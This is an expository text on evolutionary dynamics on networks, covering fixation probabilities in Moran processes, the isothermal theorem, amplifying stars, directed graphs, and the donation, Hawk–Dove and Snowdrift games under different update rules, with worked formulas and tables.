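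*Effect of the degree of an initial mutant in Moran processes* (Mohamadichamgavi and Miękisz, 2023) covers this range with simulations on networks of 500 nodes with a mean degree of 8, run 10,000 times for each starting degree at r = 1.5, 2 and 3. Some networks were random graphs, whose degrees are fairly similar, and others were scale-free, with a few large hubs. On both, the fixation probability fell as the first mutant's degree increased. The formula of Antal and colleagues was accurate near r = 1 but became less so as r grew. Mohamadichamgavi and Miękisz got a better fit by tracking the first mutant's degree until there are three mutants and then treating the population as well mixed. At r = 2, the fixation probability averaged over all starting nodes was about 0.5 on random graphs, as in a well-mixed population, and slightly higher on scale-free networks.

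They also found that mutants starting at well-connected nodes die out sooner if they fail to take over the network. Among mutants that do take over, the degree of the starting node has no effect on how long they take, because the first mutant's surroundings stop mattering early in the process.

### The isothermal theorem

On some networks, the starting node makes no difference for any r, and the fixation probability is exactly that of a well-mixed population. The 2005 work of Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak identified them through a quantity called temperature. The temperature of node j is

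T_j = Σ_i p_ij,

the expected number of offspring that land on j in N neutral steps. Each parent's shares p_ij add up to 1, so the average temperature is always 1. A network is isothermal if every node has a temperature of exactly 1. Masuda quotes the theorem that birth–death updating on such a network is equivalent to the Moran process. For fixation probabilities, the proof is short.

Suppose the mutants occupy a set S of m nodes. The number of mutants rises when a mutant's offspring lands outside S and falls when a resident's offspring lands inside. Up to a common factor, the probabilities of these events are

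- rise: r × (the sum of p_ij over all i in S and j outside S)
- fall: the sum of p_ij over all i outside S and j in S.

Let W be the sum of p_ij over all pairs with both nodes in S. The mutants' shares add up to m, and W of that stays inside S, so the sum in the first line is m − W. The temperatures of the nodes in S also add up to m, and W of that comes from inside S, so the sum in the second line is also m − W. The number of mutants is therefore r times as likely to rise as to fall, however the mutants are arranged.

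Each change in m is then an increase with probability r/(r + 1) and a decrease with probability 1/(r + 1). The expected value of r^−m after a change is

[r × r^−(m+1) + r^−(m−1)] / (r + 1) = r^−m,

so r^−m plays the part that ω plays in the neutral case. It starts at 1/r for a single mutant and ends at r^−N if the mutants take over or at 1 if they die out. If h is the probability that they take over, then h r^−N + (1 − h) = 1/r, which gives

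h = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^−N).

With 100 individuals and r = 1.1, the fixation probability is 0.091, about nine times the neutral value. The proof doesn't require edges to run in both directions. For example, a directed cycle, where each node can only replace the next one, is isothermal and has the same fixation probability as the complete graph.

Among undirected, unweighted networks, only regular ones are isothermal. In a regular network, every node has k neighbours that each contribute 1/k to its temperature, so all nodes have temperature 1. Conversely, on an isothermal network, a neutral mutant has fixation probability 1/N wherever it starts. By the 1/k law, this probability is inversely proportional to the degree of the starting node, so all degrees must be equal.

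The theorem fixes the odds that the next change in the number of mutants is a gain rather than a loss, but the time between changes still depends on the network. On a cycle, the descendants of one mutant form a single block, and only reproduction at its two boundaries changes their number. On the complete graph, any mutant can replace any resident, so changes are much more frequent while both types are common.

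### Why the star amplifies selection

If a network isn't isothermal, a single mutant at node j is r/T_j times as likely to spread to another node as to disappear, where T_j is the node's temperature. On a star with 100 nodes, the hub has a temperature of 99 and each leaf has a temperature of 1/99. A mutant at a leaf is therefore fairly safe, but it can only spread to other leaves through the hub, so selection has two chances to act.

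Suppose that m of the N − 1 leaves are mutants. Leaves replace the hub in nearly every step, and mutant leaves do so r times as often per leaf as resident ones. The odds that the hub holds a mutant are therefore about rm to N − 1 − m. When the hub reproduces, a mutant there has a second advantage of r over a resident. A mutant hub gains a leaf if its offspring lands on one of the N − 1 − m resident leaves, and a resident hub takes one back if its offspring lands on one of the m mutant leaves. The odds of gaining a leaf against losing one are then

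r × m × r × (N − 1 − m) to (N − 1 − m) × m,

or r² to 1. On a large star, a mutant with fitness r does about as well as a mutant with fitness r² in a well-mixed population.

Masuda's solution for the star gives the exact fixation probability of a randomly placed mutant. With q = (r + N − 1) / [r(r(N − 1) + 1)], it is

[1 − (N − 1)q/N − 1/(N r² q)] / [1 − q^(N−2)/r²].

As N grows, q approaches 1/r² and the whole expression approaches 1 − 1/r². With 100 nodes and r = 1.1, it equals 0.170, compared with 0.091 for a well-mixed population. A mutant takes over with probability 0.172 if it starts at a leaf and 0.002 if it starts at the hub.

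A network that raises the fixation probability of fitter mutants and lowers that of less fit ones is an amplifier of selection, and one that does the opposite is a suppressor. The star is an amplifier. The result for uncorrelated degrees doesn't apply to it, because every low-degree node has only the hub as its neighbour. Such correlations are hard to avoid in small networks. Masuda calculated the fixation probability at r = 4 for every network of six nodes, and the star had by far the highest. The formula gives 0.813 for the star and 0.750 for a well-mixed population. The average over all undirected networks was 0.758.

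Amplification tends to make fixation slower. Brewster, Nowak and Tkadlec (2023), in *Fixation times on directed graphs*, computed fixation times for all 5,048 strongly connected networks of five nodes (those with a directed path from every node to every other). The star was the slowest at both r = 1.1 and r = 2. Higher fitness doesn't always shorten fixation time. On a star of four nodes, the mean time to fixation from a leaf rises until r is about 1.023, then falls. A slight advantage lets some lineages reach fixation that would otherwise have died out, and these tend to take a long time, which raises the average.

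### Networks with one-way edges

The neutral conservation law relies on copying in both directions along each edge, so the 1/k law does not hold in general if some edges are one-way. Masuda and Ohtsuki found a set of equations that replaces it. In the next event that affects a single neutral mutant at node i, either its offspring replaces a neighbour j, leaving mutants at both i and j, or another individual replaces it and the mutant type dies out.

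To deal with the two-mutant case, imagine that each node starts with its own neutral type. Exactly one type wins in the end, so the probability that the type from i or the type from j wins is v_i + v_j. This is also the probability that mutants at both nodes take over together. Substituting it into the equation for v_i gives

v_i Σ_j p_ji = Σ_j p_ij v_j,

with the condition that all the v_i add up to 1. The sum on the left is the temperature of node i. A node therefore has a high value if others seldom replace it and if its own offspring land on nodes of high value. There are only N of these equations, instead of the 2^N − 2 needed with selection, and on an undirected network v_i proportional to 1/k_i solves them.

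A simpler estimate replaces the values v_j on the right-hand side by their average and assumes that temperature is proportional to the indegree, the number of edges that lead into a node. Under this estimate, v_i is roughly proportional to 1 over the indegree. Masuda and Ohtsuki compared this estimate with the exact solution on several networks. It worked fairly well on a random directed network of 5,000 nodes, where no larger structure links the values of distant nodes. It was considerably off on a scale-free network, mainly because many nodes have small indegrees, which can only be whole numbers. It also failed on an email network of 9,079 people and on a small-world network, a ring of mostly local connections with a few long-range shortcuts.

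The estimate fails most clearly on a network with two modules of 2,500 nodes each. Nodes send an average of 10 edges to others in their own module. Nodes in one module also send an average of 0.4 edges each to the other module, and 0.1 edges per node lead back. Mutants in the module that sends out more edges are about four times as likely to take over, in line with the ratio of 0.4 to 0.1, but the estimate gives the two modules nearly equal values because their average indegrees are nearly the same. Treating each module as a single node gives the same factor of four, because the factor depends on how often offspring cross from one module to the other. Multiplying the estimate by this factor brings it roughly into agreement with the exact values.

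The estimate is exact on some directed networks. Brewster and colleagues call a network balanced if, for every node, the average of 1/indegree over the nodes it sends edges to equals the average of 1/outdegree over the nodes it receives edges from. This is the condition for 1/indegree to solve the equations above. All undirected networks and regular directed networks are balanced, as are some strong amplifiers.

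The neutral values still help predict fixation under selection. In Masuda and Ohtsuki's simulations on a random directed network of 200 nodes, mutants with r = 4 were more likely to fix when they started at nodes with higher neutral values. But one-way edges usually weaken the effect of fitness. In Masuda's survey of six-node networks at r = 4, the average fixation probability over all 1,047,008 strongly connected networks was 0.742, below the 0.750 of a well-mixed population, and most directed networks were suppressors.

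One-way edges can also make fixation extremely slow. On undirected networks, the mean fixation time grows no faster than some power of N. Brewster and colleagues prove that the same is true of balanced networks for every r of at least 1, though their bound of N^14 steps is loose. But they also describe a network of four columns in which advancing mutants must spread through a column where residents constantly replace them, and advancing residents are likewise replaced by mutants. The mean fixation time grows exponentially with the size of this network at r = 1.1, but only as a power of N at r = 100.

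## When can a game on a network be reduced to counting the mutants?

With fixed fitness on a regular network, the number of mutants is always r times as likely to rise as to fall, so the arrangement of the mutants doesn't affect which type wins. In a game, the arrangement affects payoffs and therefore fitness. But some networks are so symmetric that the number of mutants, alone or with one other number, still determines these odds. On these networks one can solve a game exactly and check whether a fixed r reproduces the result.

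### The product formula

Let m be the number of mutants, here cooperators. If all the configurations with m mutants that can arise have the same probability of gaining a mutant in the next step and the same probability of losing one, then m follows a one-dimensional birth–death Markov chain. To calculate fixation probabilities, it is enough for the ratio of these two probabilities to depend only on m, because the time between changes doesn't affect which type wins.

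Let γ_m be the probability of losing a mutant divided by the probability of gaining one, and let h_m be the probability that m mutants take over. Considering the next change in the count gives

h_(m+1) − h_m = γ_m (h_m − h_(m−1)).

Each increment in h is therefore γ_m times the one before it. The first increment is h_1 − h_0 = ρ_C, because h_0 is 0, and all N increments add up to 1. This gives the product formula:

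ρ_C = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1)).

The last increment, 1 − h_(N−1), is the probability that a single defector takes over. It equals ρ_C times all the γ's, so

ρ_C / ρ_D = 1 / (γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1)).

If every γ_m is 1/r, the formula reduces to the fixation probability of the Moran process. De Souza and Neves (2020), in *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes*, trace the exact solution back to Moran's original work and note that it extends to fitness that changes with the number of mutants. The order of the γ's affects ρ_C but not the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D, so selection can favour the same strategy on two networks even when both fixation probabilities differ between them.

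### The complete graph

On the complete graph, birth–death updating with payoffs from a game is the frequency-dependent Moran process, which Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) studied in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*. In the donation game with m cooperators, the payoffs are

- cooperator: b(m − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- defector: bm/(N − 1).

A defector has one more cooperating neighbour than a cooperator does, because a cooperator is not its own neighbour. The cooperator's payoff is therefore lower by c + b/(N − 1), whatever the value of m.

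The count rises when a cooperator's offspring lands on a defector and falls in the reverse case. The two probabilities contain the same factor, m(N − m)/(N − 1) divided by the total fitness, so 1/γ_m is simply the fitness of a cooperator divided by that of a defector. With F = exp(δu), this ratio depends only on the difference in payoff:

r = exp(−δ(c + b/(N − 1))).

The donation game therefore has exactly the same fixation probabilities as an invasion process with this fixed r, at any selection strength. If every step includes a reproduction, the number of steps until fixation also has the same distribution, because the chance that the parent is a cooperator depends only on m and the fitness ratio. In continuous time, the durations differ.

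This r depends on population size, unlike a mutant's fitness in the invasion process. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, r is 0.779 for three individuals, 0.875 for ten and nearly 0.905 for a very large population.

The exponential map has a biological interpretation as well as a mathematical advantage. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) derives it from K interactions, each of which multiplies fitness by exp(δu/K), where u is the payoff from that interaction. The product of these factors is the exponential of δ times the average payoff.

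With the linear map F = 1 + δu, the fitness ratio is

1 − δ(c + b/(N − 1)) / (1 + δbm/(N − 1)).

The difference in fitness is still constant, but it matters less as cooperation raises everyone's fitness. With ten individuals and the same payoffs, the fitness ratio rises from 0.871 with one cooperator to 0.897 with nine. This ratio equals the exponential model's r only to first order in δ. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) finds the same pattern for Moran processes with other fitness functions. The first-order term in the fixation probability depends only on payoff differences, while the second-order term also depends on the payoffs themselves.

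The first-order approximation is accurate only if δ is small compared with 1/N. It gives ρ_C/ρ_D ≈ 1 − δ((N − 1)c + b), which is −0.2 in the example with ten individuals, but a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

### Games without a constant payoff gap

The donation game is a special case even with exponential fitness. Consider a general game in which strategy A earns R against A and S against B, while B earns T against A and P against B. With m individuals playing A on the complete graph, A's payoff minus B's is

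[(m − 1)R + (N − m)S − mT − (N − m − 1)P] / (N − 1).

Each additional A player changes this difference by (R − S − T + P)/(N − 1). The difference stays constant only if R + P = S + T. In the donation game both sums are b − c, but most games don't meet this condition.

The Hawk–Dove game shows how much the fitness ratio can change. Two animals contest a resource of value V. A Hawk takes it from a Dove, two Doves each get half on average, and two Hawks fight, with the loser getting a payoff of −K. In *Evolutionary games on graphs and the speed of the evolutionary process*, Broom, Hadjichrysanthou and Rychtář (2010) solved this game exactly on the complete graph, the cycle and the star. They call their update rule the invasion process, although fitness in their model is an individual's average payoff against its neighbours. In their example, V is 5 and everyone has a background fitness of 5,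 so a Hawk gets (15 − K)/2 against a Hawk and 10 against a Dove, and a Dove gets 5 against a Hawk and 7.5 against a Dove.

Suppose K = 13 and the population is a complete graph of 60 nodes. A single Hawk has 1.34 times the fitness of a Dove, but when only one Dove is left, a Hawk has 0.23 times the Dove's fitness. The number of Hawks is more likely to rise than to fall when m − 1 is less than NV/K, which here means up to 24 Hawks. Selection therefore keeps the population near a mixture of the two types until chance eliminates one of them. A fixed r cannot produce this effect, because it shifts the count in the same direction at every m.

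### The cycle

On a cycle, the descendants of a single mutant always form one block, so their number determines the configuration except for the block's position. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) used this in *Evolutionary games on cycles* to solve two-strategy games exactly.

Suppose there are at least two cooperators and two defectors. The cooperator at each end of the block has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, and so does the defector next to it. Their payoffs are b/2 − c and b/2. The benefit cancels, and with exponential fitness the count is

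r = exp(−δc)

times as likely to rise as to fall.

The benefit doesn't cancel when only one individual of either type is left. A single cooperator has no cooperating neighbour and earns −c, while each defector next to it still earns b/2. A single defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns b, while each cooperator next to it earns b/2 − c. In both cases the payoff gap is c + b/2, so

r = exp(−δ(c + b/2)).

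The product formula combines N − 3 steps of the first kind with two of the second:

ρ_C / ρ_D = exp(−δ(N − 3)c) × exp(−2δ(c + b/2)) = exp(−δ((N − 1)c + b)).

The complete graph gives the same result, because each of its N − 1 steps contributes exp(−δ(c + b/(N − 1))). The effect of the benefit is therefore spread evenly over all steps, rather than concentrated in the first and last as it is on the cycle.

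The agreement extends to every two-strategy game with exponential fitness. Adding up the payoff gaps over all values of m gives, on both networks,

ρ_A / ρ_B = exp(δ[(N − 2)(R − P) + N(S − T)]/2).

Ohtsuki and Nowak found the same combination of payoffs at weak selection, using linear fitness and summed payoffs. With linear fitness, the results for the two networks no longer match exactly. The table gives them for the donation game with ten individuals, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1.

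| Network and fitness map | ρ_C | ρ_D | ρ_C/ρ_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, exponential | 0.0511 | 0.1695 | 0.3012 |
| Cycle, exponential | 0.0519 | 0.1722 | 0.3012 |
| Complete graph, linear | 0.0532 | 0.1596 | 0.3332 |
| Cycle, linear | 0.0545 | 0.1630 | 0.3344 |

The second row also shows that no fixed r can reproduce the game on the cycle. In the invasion process on a cycle of ten nodes, ρ_C/ρ_D is r^9, so matching the game's ratio requires r = 0.875. With that r, ρ_C is 0.0511, as on the complete graph, but in the game on the cycle it is 0.0519.

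The difference is larger in big populations. On a very large complete graph, a single defector takes over with probability 0.095, regardless of the benefit. On a very large cycle, the probability is 0.109. The first defector gets the benefit from both neighbours, while each neighbour has only one cooperating neighbour left. This early advantage doesn't fade as the population grows.

For a general game on the cycle, the ratio of gains to losses is the same at every m between 2 and N − 2, even if R + P differs from S + T, because the competing individuals at a boundary always have one neighbour of each type. Ohtsuki and Nowak therefore find that in a large population, under both weak and strong selection, A is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over, and B less likely, if R + S is greater than T + P.

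This also removes the pull towards a mixture that slows fixation on the complete graph. Broom and colleagues started with a single Dove among Hawks on a complete graph of 60 nodes and found that fixation of either type took longest near K = 2V. It took even longer than on the star, which is very slow under fixed fitness. A cycle has no such pull, and *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) proves that fixation time there grows only as a power of N for some games that favour coexistence.

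### The star

On a star, the number of mutants is not enough to describe the state, even when fitness is fixed, because it leaves out the hub's type. But the leaves are interchangeable, so the hub's type and the number m of cooperating leaves describe every configuration. Broom and colleagues used this description to solve games on the star under birth–death updating, and *Evolutionary games on star graphs under various updating rules* (Hadjichrysanthou, Broom and Rychtář, 2011) extended the solution to three other rules.

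With a cooperator at the hub, the next change is either the gain of a cooperating leaf or the loss of the hub. Any of the N − 1 − m defecting leaves can replace the hub, and the hub's offspring lands on one of them with probability (N − 1 − m)/(N − 1). The number of defecting leaves cancels, and the next change is a gain with probability

F_hub / (F_hub + (N − 1)F_leaf),

where F_leaf is the fitness of a defecting leaf. With a defector at the hub, the same expression gives the probability that the next change is the loss of a cooperating leaf, with F_leaf now the fitness of a cooperating leaf. Solving for one value of m after another leads to a formula much like the product formula, in which the ratio of these loss and gain probabilities replaces γ_m.

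On a large star, (N − 1)F_leaf is much larger than F_hub, so each probability is close to F_hub/((N − 1)F_leaf). In the donation game, three payoff differences then determine the odds:

- With the same leaves around it, a cooperating hub earns c less than a defecting one.
- The defecting leaves that can replace a cooperating hub earn b.
- The cooperating leaves that can replace a defecting hub earn −c.

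With exponential fitness, the ratio of the gain probability to the loss probability is therefore about exp(−δ(2c + b)) for every m. A large star effectively squares a fixed fitness, so the game behaves approximately like an invasion process on the star with r = exp(−δ(c + b/2)), compared with r = exp(−δc) on a large complete graph. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, r is 0.779 on the star and 0.905 on the complete graph. The star is much worse for cooperators even with ten nodes, where the exact formula gives ρ_C = 0.009 and ρ_D = 0.334.

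A star can also change which strategy selection favours. For a large star with averaged payoffs, expanding the criterion of Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues for small δ shows that selection favours A if

R + 3S > 3T + P.

Their paper instead gives the weak-selection condition as R + S > T + P for all four rules. That condition doesn't follow from their formula for birth–death updating, though it holds if individuals add up their payoffs, because the hub's payoff then outweighs those of the leaves. The two conditions can give different results. If R = 5, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 3, weak selection favours A on large complete graphs and cycles but B on large stars with averaged payoffs.

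The Hawk–Dove game also gives different results on the three networks. The table shows the probability that a single Hawk takes over a very large population of Doves, based on the limits that Broom and colleagues derived.

| Cost of a fight, K | Complete graph | Cycle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.625 |

On the complete graph, Hawks risk dying out only while they are rare, and rare Hawks seldom meet each other, so the cost of fighting, K, has no effect if it is below 2V. On the star, Hawks at the leaves meet only the hub, and by the time many of them face a Hawk there, Hawks are almost certain to take over. On the cycle, the Hawks at the ends of the block always have one Hawk neighbour, so K affects them from the start.

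De Souza and Neves solved a different model of the star, in which each individual's payoff comes from the whole population and only reproduction is local. With these payoffs, the donation game with exponential fitness is exactly equivalent to the invasion process. Cooperators earn c + b/(N − 1) less than defectors in every configuration on any network, so their relative fitness is the same r as on the complete graph, and the game has the same replacement probabilities as the invasion process with that r. On a large star, the relevant ratio is about exp(−2δc), without the factor exp(−δb) that appears when individuals play only with their neighbours.

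### Why the count is usually not enough

Even on a cycle, the number of mutants does not always determine how likely that number is to rise or fall. Suppose two cooperators start on a long cycle, again with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.1 and exponential fitness. If they are next to each other, their number is 0.905 times as likely to rise as to fall. If they are far apart, each has only defecting neighbours and the ratio is 0.779. If a single defector separates them, it receives the benefit from both and the ratio is 0.721. The exact solution avoids these cases only because it starts from a single mutant, whose descendants stay in one unbroken block.

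On most other networks, even one mutant can produce groups of different shapes. Take two triangles and join each node of one to the matching node of the other. This triangular prism has six nodes with three neighbours each. When a single cooperator reproduces, its offspring lands either in the same triangle or in the other one. Both outcomes leave two neighbouring cooperators and four edges between cooperators and defectors, but the defectors' payoffs differ:

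- If the cooperators are in different triangles, four defectors each have one cooperating neighbour. The number of cooperators is 0.905 times as likely to rise as to fall.
- If they are in the same triangle, the third node of that triangle has two cooperating neighbours and a higher fitness. The ratio is 0.860.

With fixed fitness, both ratios would be r, as on any regular network. In a game, the fitness values at the two ends of an edge can differ from one edge to another, so the overall ratio of gains to losses depends on how the mutants are arranged.

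This makes exact solutions rare. Hadjichrysanthou, in a doctoral thesis, counts the configurations that a calculation has to distinguish. With N individuals, there are N + 1 on the complete graph, and also on the cycle if the mutants start in one block (21 for N = 20). There are 2N on the star (40), and up to 2^N on a network without symmetry (1,048,576).

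## What does birth–death updating do to games on regular networks?

On most regular networks, payoffs depend on how the types are arranged, and there are too many arrangements for the kind of exact solution that works on a cycle. In 2006, Ohtsuki and colleagues, and then Ohtsuki and Nowak, used an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours instead of whole arrangements. This gives a short equation for the share of each strategy over time. In the donation game, the approximation predicts that birth–death updating never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. Ten years later, an exact proof confirmed this for weak selection.

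Both 2006 papers assume weak selection, a very large population and a regular network of degree k ≥ 3. They sum payoffs over neighbours, but on a regular network, averaging them instead changes only the speed of the dynamics.

### Pair approximation

Let a share z of the population play strategy A and the rest play B. In a well-mixed population, a random neighbour of any individual would be an A with probability z. On a network, offspring settle next to their parents, so a random neighbour of an A is an A with probability greater than z. Pair approximation describes this clustering with two local frequencies: q_A|A is the probability that a random neighbour of an A is an A, and q_A|B is the probability that a random neighbour of a B is an A.

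The approximation assumes that, given a neighbour's type, a node's type does not depend on anyone two steps away. A node's k neighbours are then independent draws, and z and q_A|A determine everything else. For example, counting the A–B pairs from either end gives z(1 − q_A|A) = (1 − z) q_A|B.

Local frequencies change even without selection, because each reproduction affects the number of A–A pairs:

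- If an A replaces a neighbouring B, the new A forms a pair with its parent and with any As among its other k − 1 neighbours. The average gain is 1 + (k − 1) q_A|B pairs.
- If a B replaces a neighbouring A, that A's pairs with its other neighbours disappear. The average loss is (k − 1) q_A|A pairs.

At neutrality the two events are equally likely, so the number of pairs settles when

(k − 1) q_A|A = 1 + (k − 1) q_A|B.

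Together with the pair count above, this gives

q_A|A = z + (1 − z)/(k − 1) and q_A|B = z(k − 2)/(k − 1).

If everyone has four neighbours and the two types are equally common, two thirds of an A's neighbours are As, compared with one third of a B's neighbours. Even if only 1% of the population are As, about a third of an A's neighbours are As.

The share z changes much more slowly than the local frequencies, because on a regular network its expected change is zero without selection and only proportional to δ under weak selection. The local frequencies therefore settle before z has moved noticeably, and then follow z as it changes.

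### The replicator equation on graphs

The share of As can change only where an A and a B are neighbours. Under birth–death updating on a regular network, each replaces the other with a probability proportional to its own fitness, so the expected gain for A is proportional to A's payoff minus B's.

Let a_ij be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. The A on a mixed edge has one B neighbour for certain, and its other k − 1 neighbours follow the local frequencies. The same holds for the B with the types reversed. On average, the A's total payoff minus the B's is

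a_AB − a_BA + (k − 1)[q_A|A a_AA + q_B|A a_AB − q_A|B a_BA − q_B|B a_BB].

With the settled local frequencies, this becomes

(k − 2)(f_A − f_B) + a_AA + a_AB − a_BA − a_BB,

where f_A = z a_AA + (1 − z) a_AB is A's average payoff per encounter in a well-mixed population, and f_B is the same for B. Dividing by k − 2 and dropping constant factors, which only set the speed, gives

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(f_A − f_B + g_AB), with g_AB = (a_AA + a_AB − a_BA − a_BB)/(k − 2).

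Without g_AB, this is the replicator equation, the standard model of evolutionary games in an infinite well-mixed population. Ohtsuki and Nowak derive the version with the extra term for any number of strategies and call it the replicator equation on graphs. If z_i is the share of strategy i and φ the mean payoff, it reads

dz_i/dt = z_i [Σ_j z_j (a_ij + g_ij) − φ], with g_ij = (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(k − 2).

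In this approximation, moving a game from a well-mixed population to a regular network amounts to adding g_ij to each entry of the payoff matrix. Since g_ij = −g_ji, one strategy's gain from this local competition is another's loss, and the mean payoff stays the same. The effect disappears as k grows.

The quantity g_ij is positive if i earns more than j against an opponent equally likely to play either. Birth–death updating on a regular network therefore gives an extra advantage to the strategy that does better in an even mixture of the two.

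### Death–birth and imitation updating

Ohtsuki and Nowak apply the same method to death–birth updating and to a rule called imitation. Under imitation, a random individual keeps its own strategy or copies one of its k neighbours, choosing among these k + 1 individuals with probability proportional to their fitness. Both rules give the same settled local frequencies as birth–death updating and the same equation, but with different added payoffs.

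| Update rule | Added payoff g_ij |
|---|---|
| Birth–death | [(a_ii − a_jj) + (a_ij − a_ji)] / (k − 2) |
| Death–birth | [(k + 1)(a_ii − a_jj) + (a_ij − a_ji)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(a_ii − a_jj) + 3(a_ij − a_ji)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

Birth–death, imitation and death–birth updating all give the difference a_ii − a_jj the same weight, 1/(k − 2). This difference compares what each strategy earns against its own kind, which matters because strategies cluster. The rules differ in the weight they give a_ij − a_ji, which compares what the two strategies earn against each other. With k = 4, this weight is 1/2 under birth–death updating, 3/14 under imitation and 1/10 under death–birth updating.

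### The donation game

In a well-mixed population, cooperators in the donation game earn c less than defectors, so f_C − f_D = −c. Cooperators do better among their own kind by a_CC − a_DD = b − c, but they do worse in a direct encounter by a_CD − a_DC = −(b + c). Birth–death updating weights the two equally, so the benefit cancels and g_CD = −2c/(k − 2). The full equations are

- birth–death: dz/dt = −z(1 − z) ck/(k − 2)
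- death–birth: dz/dt = z(1 − z) k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- imitation: dz/dt = z(1 − z) k[b − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)]

where z is the share of cooperators. Cooperation always loses under birth–death updating. It wins under death–birth updating if b/c is greater than k, and under imitation if b/c is greater than k + 2. The table gives the factor that multiplies z(1 − z) when k = 4 and c = 1. Only the signs are comparable between columns, because the equations leave out constants that differ between the rules.

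| Benefit b | Birth–death | Death–birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −0.40 | −0.86 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| 7 | −2 | 1.20 | 0.29 |

The extra 2 in the threshold for imitation comes from the individual's own fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that imitation is death–birth updating on a network where every node also has an edge to itself. Both ends of this loop are at the same node, so if it counts twice towards the degree, the degree is k + 2 and the two thresholds follow the same rule.

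These equations describe average change in an infinite population. To get fixation probabilities, Ohtsuki and colleagues add the random fluctuations of a large finite population. The thresholds stay the same. When cooperation wins, ρ_C is above 1/N and ρ_D below it, and when it loses, the reverse is true. For a general game under birth–death updating, with payoffs R, S, T and P as before, a single A is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if

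(k + 1)R + (2k − 1)S > (k + 1)T + (2k − 1)P.

For the donation game, this reduces to −3kc > 0, which is never true.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the other two thresholds in simulations with up to 500 individuals and a million runs for each fixation probability. The results agreed well with the theory on regular networks and somewhat less well on random and scale-free networks, where k is the mean degree.

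### Why clustering does not help cooperators

The cancellation is easiest to see on a single edge between a cooperator and a defector. Suppose k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, and half the population cooperates. On average, two of the cooperator's other three neighbours cooperate, compared with one of the defector's other three. The defector also gets help from the cooperator it is competing with, so both have two cooperating neighbours and receive a total benefit of 10. The cooperator loses 4 by helping its four neighbours, which leaves it with 6 and the defector with 10.

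The equation for settled local frequencies implies this equality for any k and z. If the A players are cooperators, a cooperator on a mixed edge has (k − 1) q_C|C cooperating neighbours, and the defector on that edge has 1 + (k − 1) q_C|D. Clustering stops increasing when these two numbers are equal.

*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) makes it possible to separate the two effects. In its model of a well-mixed population, two individuals that compete also play each other, and their other k − 1 partners are random. With averaged payoffs, a cooperator then earns c + b/k less than a defecting competitor. The b/k is the benefit it gives that competitor, which makes the competitor more likely to reproduce and replace it. On a network, clustering gives the cooperator one extra cooperating neighbour, which is worth b/k. This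 leaves a disadvantage of c, the same as in an invasion process with r = 1 − δc.

Under death–birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the individual that has just died, and they are usually not neighbours of each other. Any help from the dead individual went to all of them, so it does not affect which of them is ahead. In the example, if a defector dies, a neighbouring cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b − 4c = 6, while a neighbouring defector has one and earns b = 5. The cooperator keeps the gain from clustering and is ahead by b − kc = 1.

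Allen and Nowak show that cooperation fails under birth–death updating on sufficiently symmetric networks, even if individuals play with one set of neighbours and send their offspring to another. The common explanation, that cooperation fails because individuals help the same neighbours they compete with, is therefore incomplete in their view. In their derivation, weak selection favours cooperation under birth–death updating only if a cooperator earns more on average than the individuals its offspring can replace. Those individuals receive slightly more help than the cooperator does, because a cooperator doesn't help itself.

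### Games whose outcome changes

Birth–death updating doesn't sustain cooperation in the donation game, but it can change the outcome of other games. In the Snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks two drivers. Clearing it costs c and gets both home, which is worth b to each. If both shovel, each earns b − c/2. If only one does, the shoveller earns b − c and the other earns b. If neither does, both earn nothing. Shovelling is better against a defector, so a well-mixed population settles at a mixture with a share 1 − r_s of cooperators, where r_s = c/(2b − c).

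Under birth–death updating on a regular network, the replicator equation on graphs gives

z* = 1 − r_s + (1 − 2r_s)/(k − 2),

or 0 or 1 if the formula falls outside that range. The share of cooperators is higher than in a well-mixed population if b/c is above 3/2 and lower if it is below. At 3/2 the well-mixed population is half cooperators, so the network moves the mixture further towards whichever type is already more common. One type can even disappear. With k = 4, defectors die out if b/c is above 2.5, and cooperators do if it is below about 1.17.

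The table compares the equilibrium share of cooperators for k = 4. The third column is for the well-mixed population in which competitors always play each other.

| b/c | Well-mixed | Well-mixed, competitors play each other | Network, birth–death | Network, death–birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1 |
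| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 simulations that spatial structure can reduce cooperation in the Snowdrift game. Ohtsuki and Nowak's result for b/c below 3/2 agrees with this. Hauert and Miękisz argue that the conclusion depends on what the network is compared with. A network never lowers the share of cooperators relative to a well-mixed population where competitors also play each other. This comparison isolates the effect of clustering, while the comparison in the first two studies gives the total effect of moving the game to a network, which can be negative.

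In coordination games, where players do best by matching their opponent, birth–death updating favours the safer strategy. Suppose A earns 2.8 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 2 against B. Everyone earns most when all play A, but B is safer because it earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. In a well-mixed population, A takes over only if its initial share is above 0.53. With k = 4, this threshold rises to 0.55 under birth–death updating and falls to 0.45 under death–birth updating.

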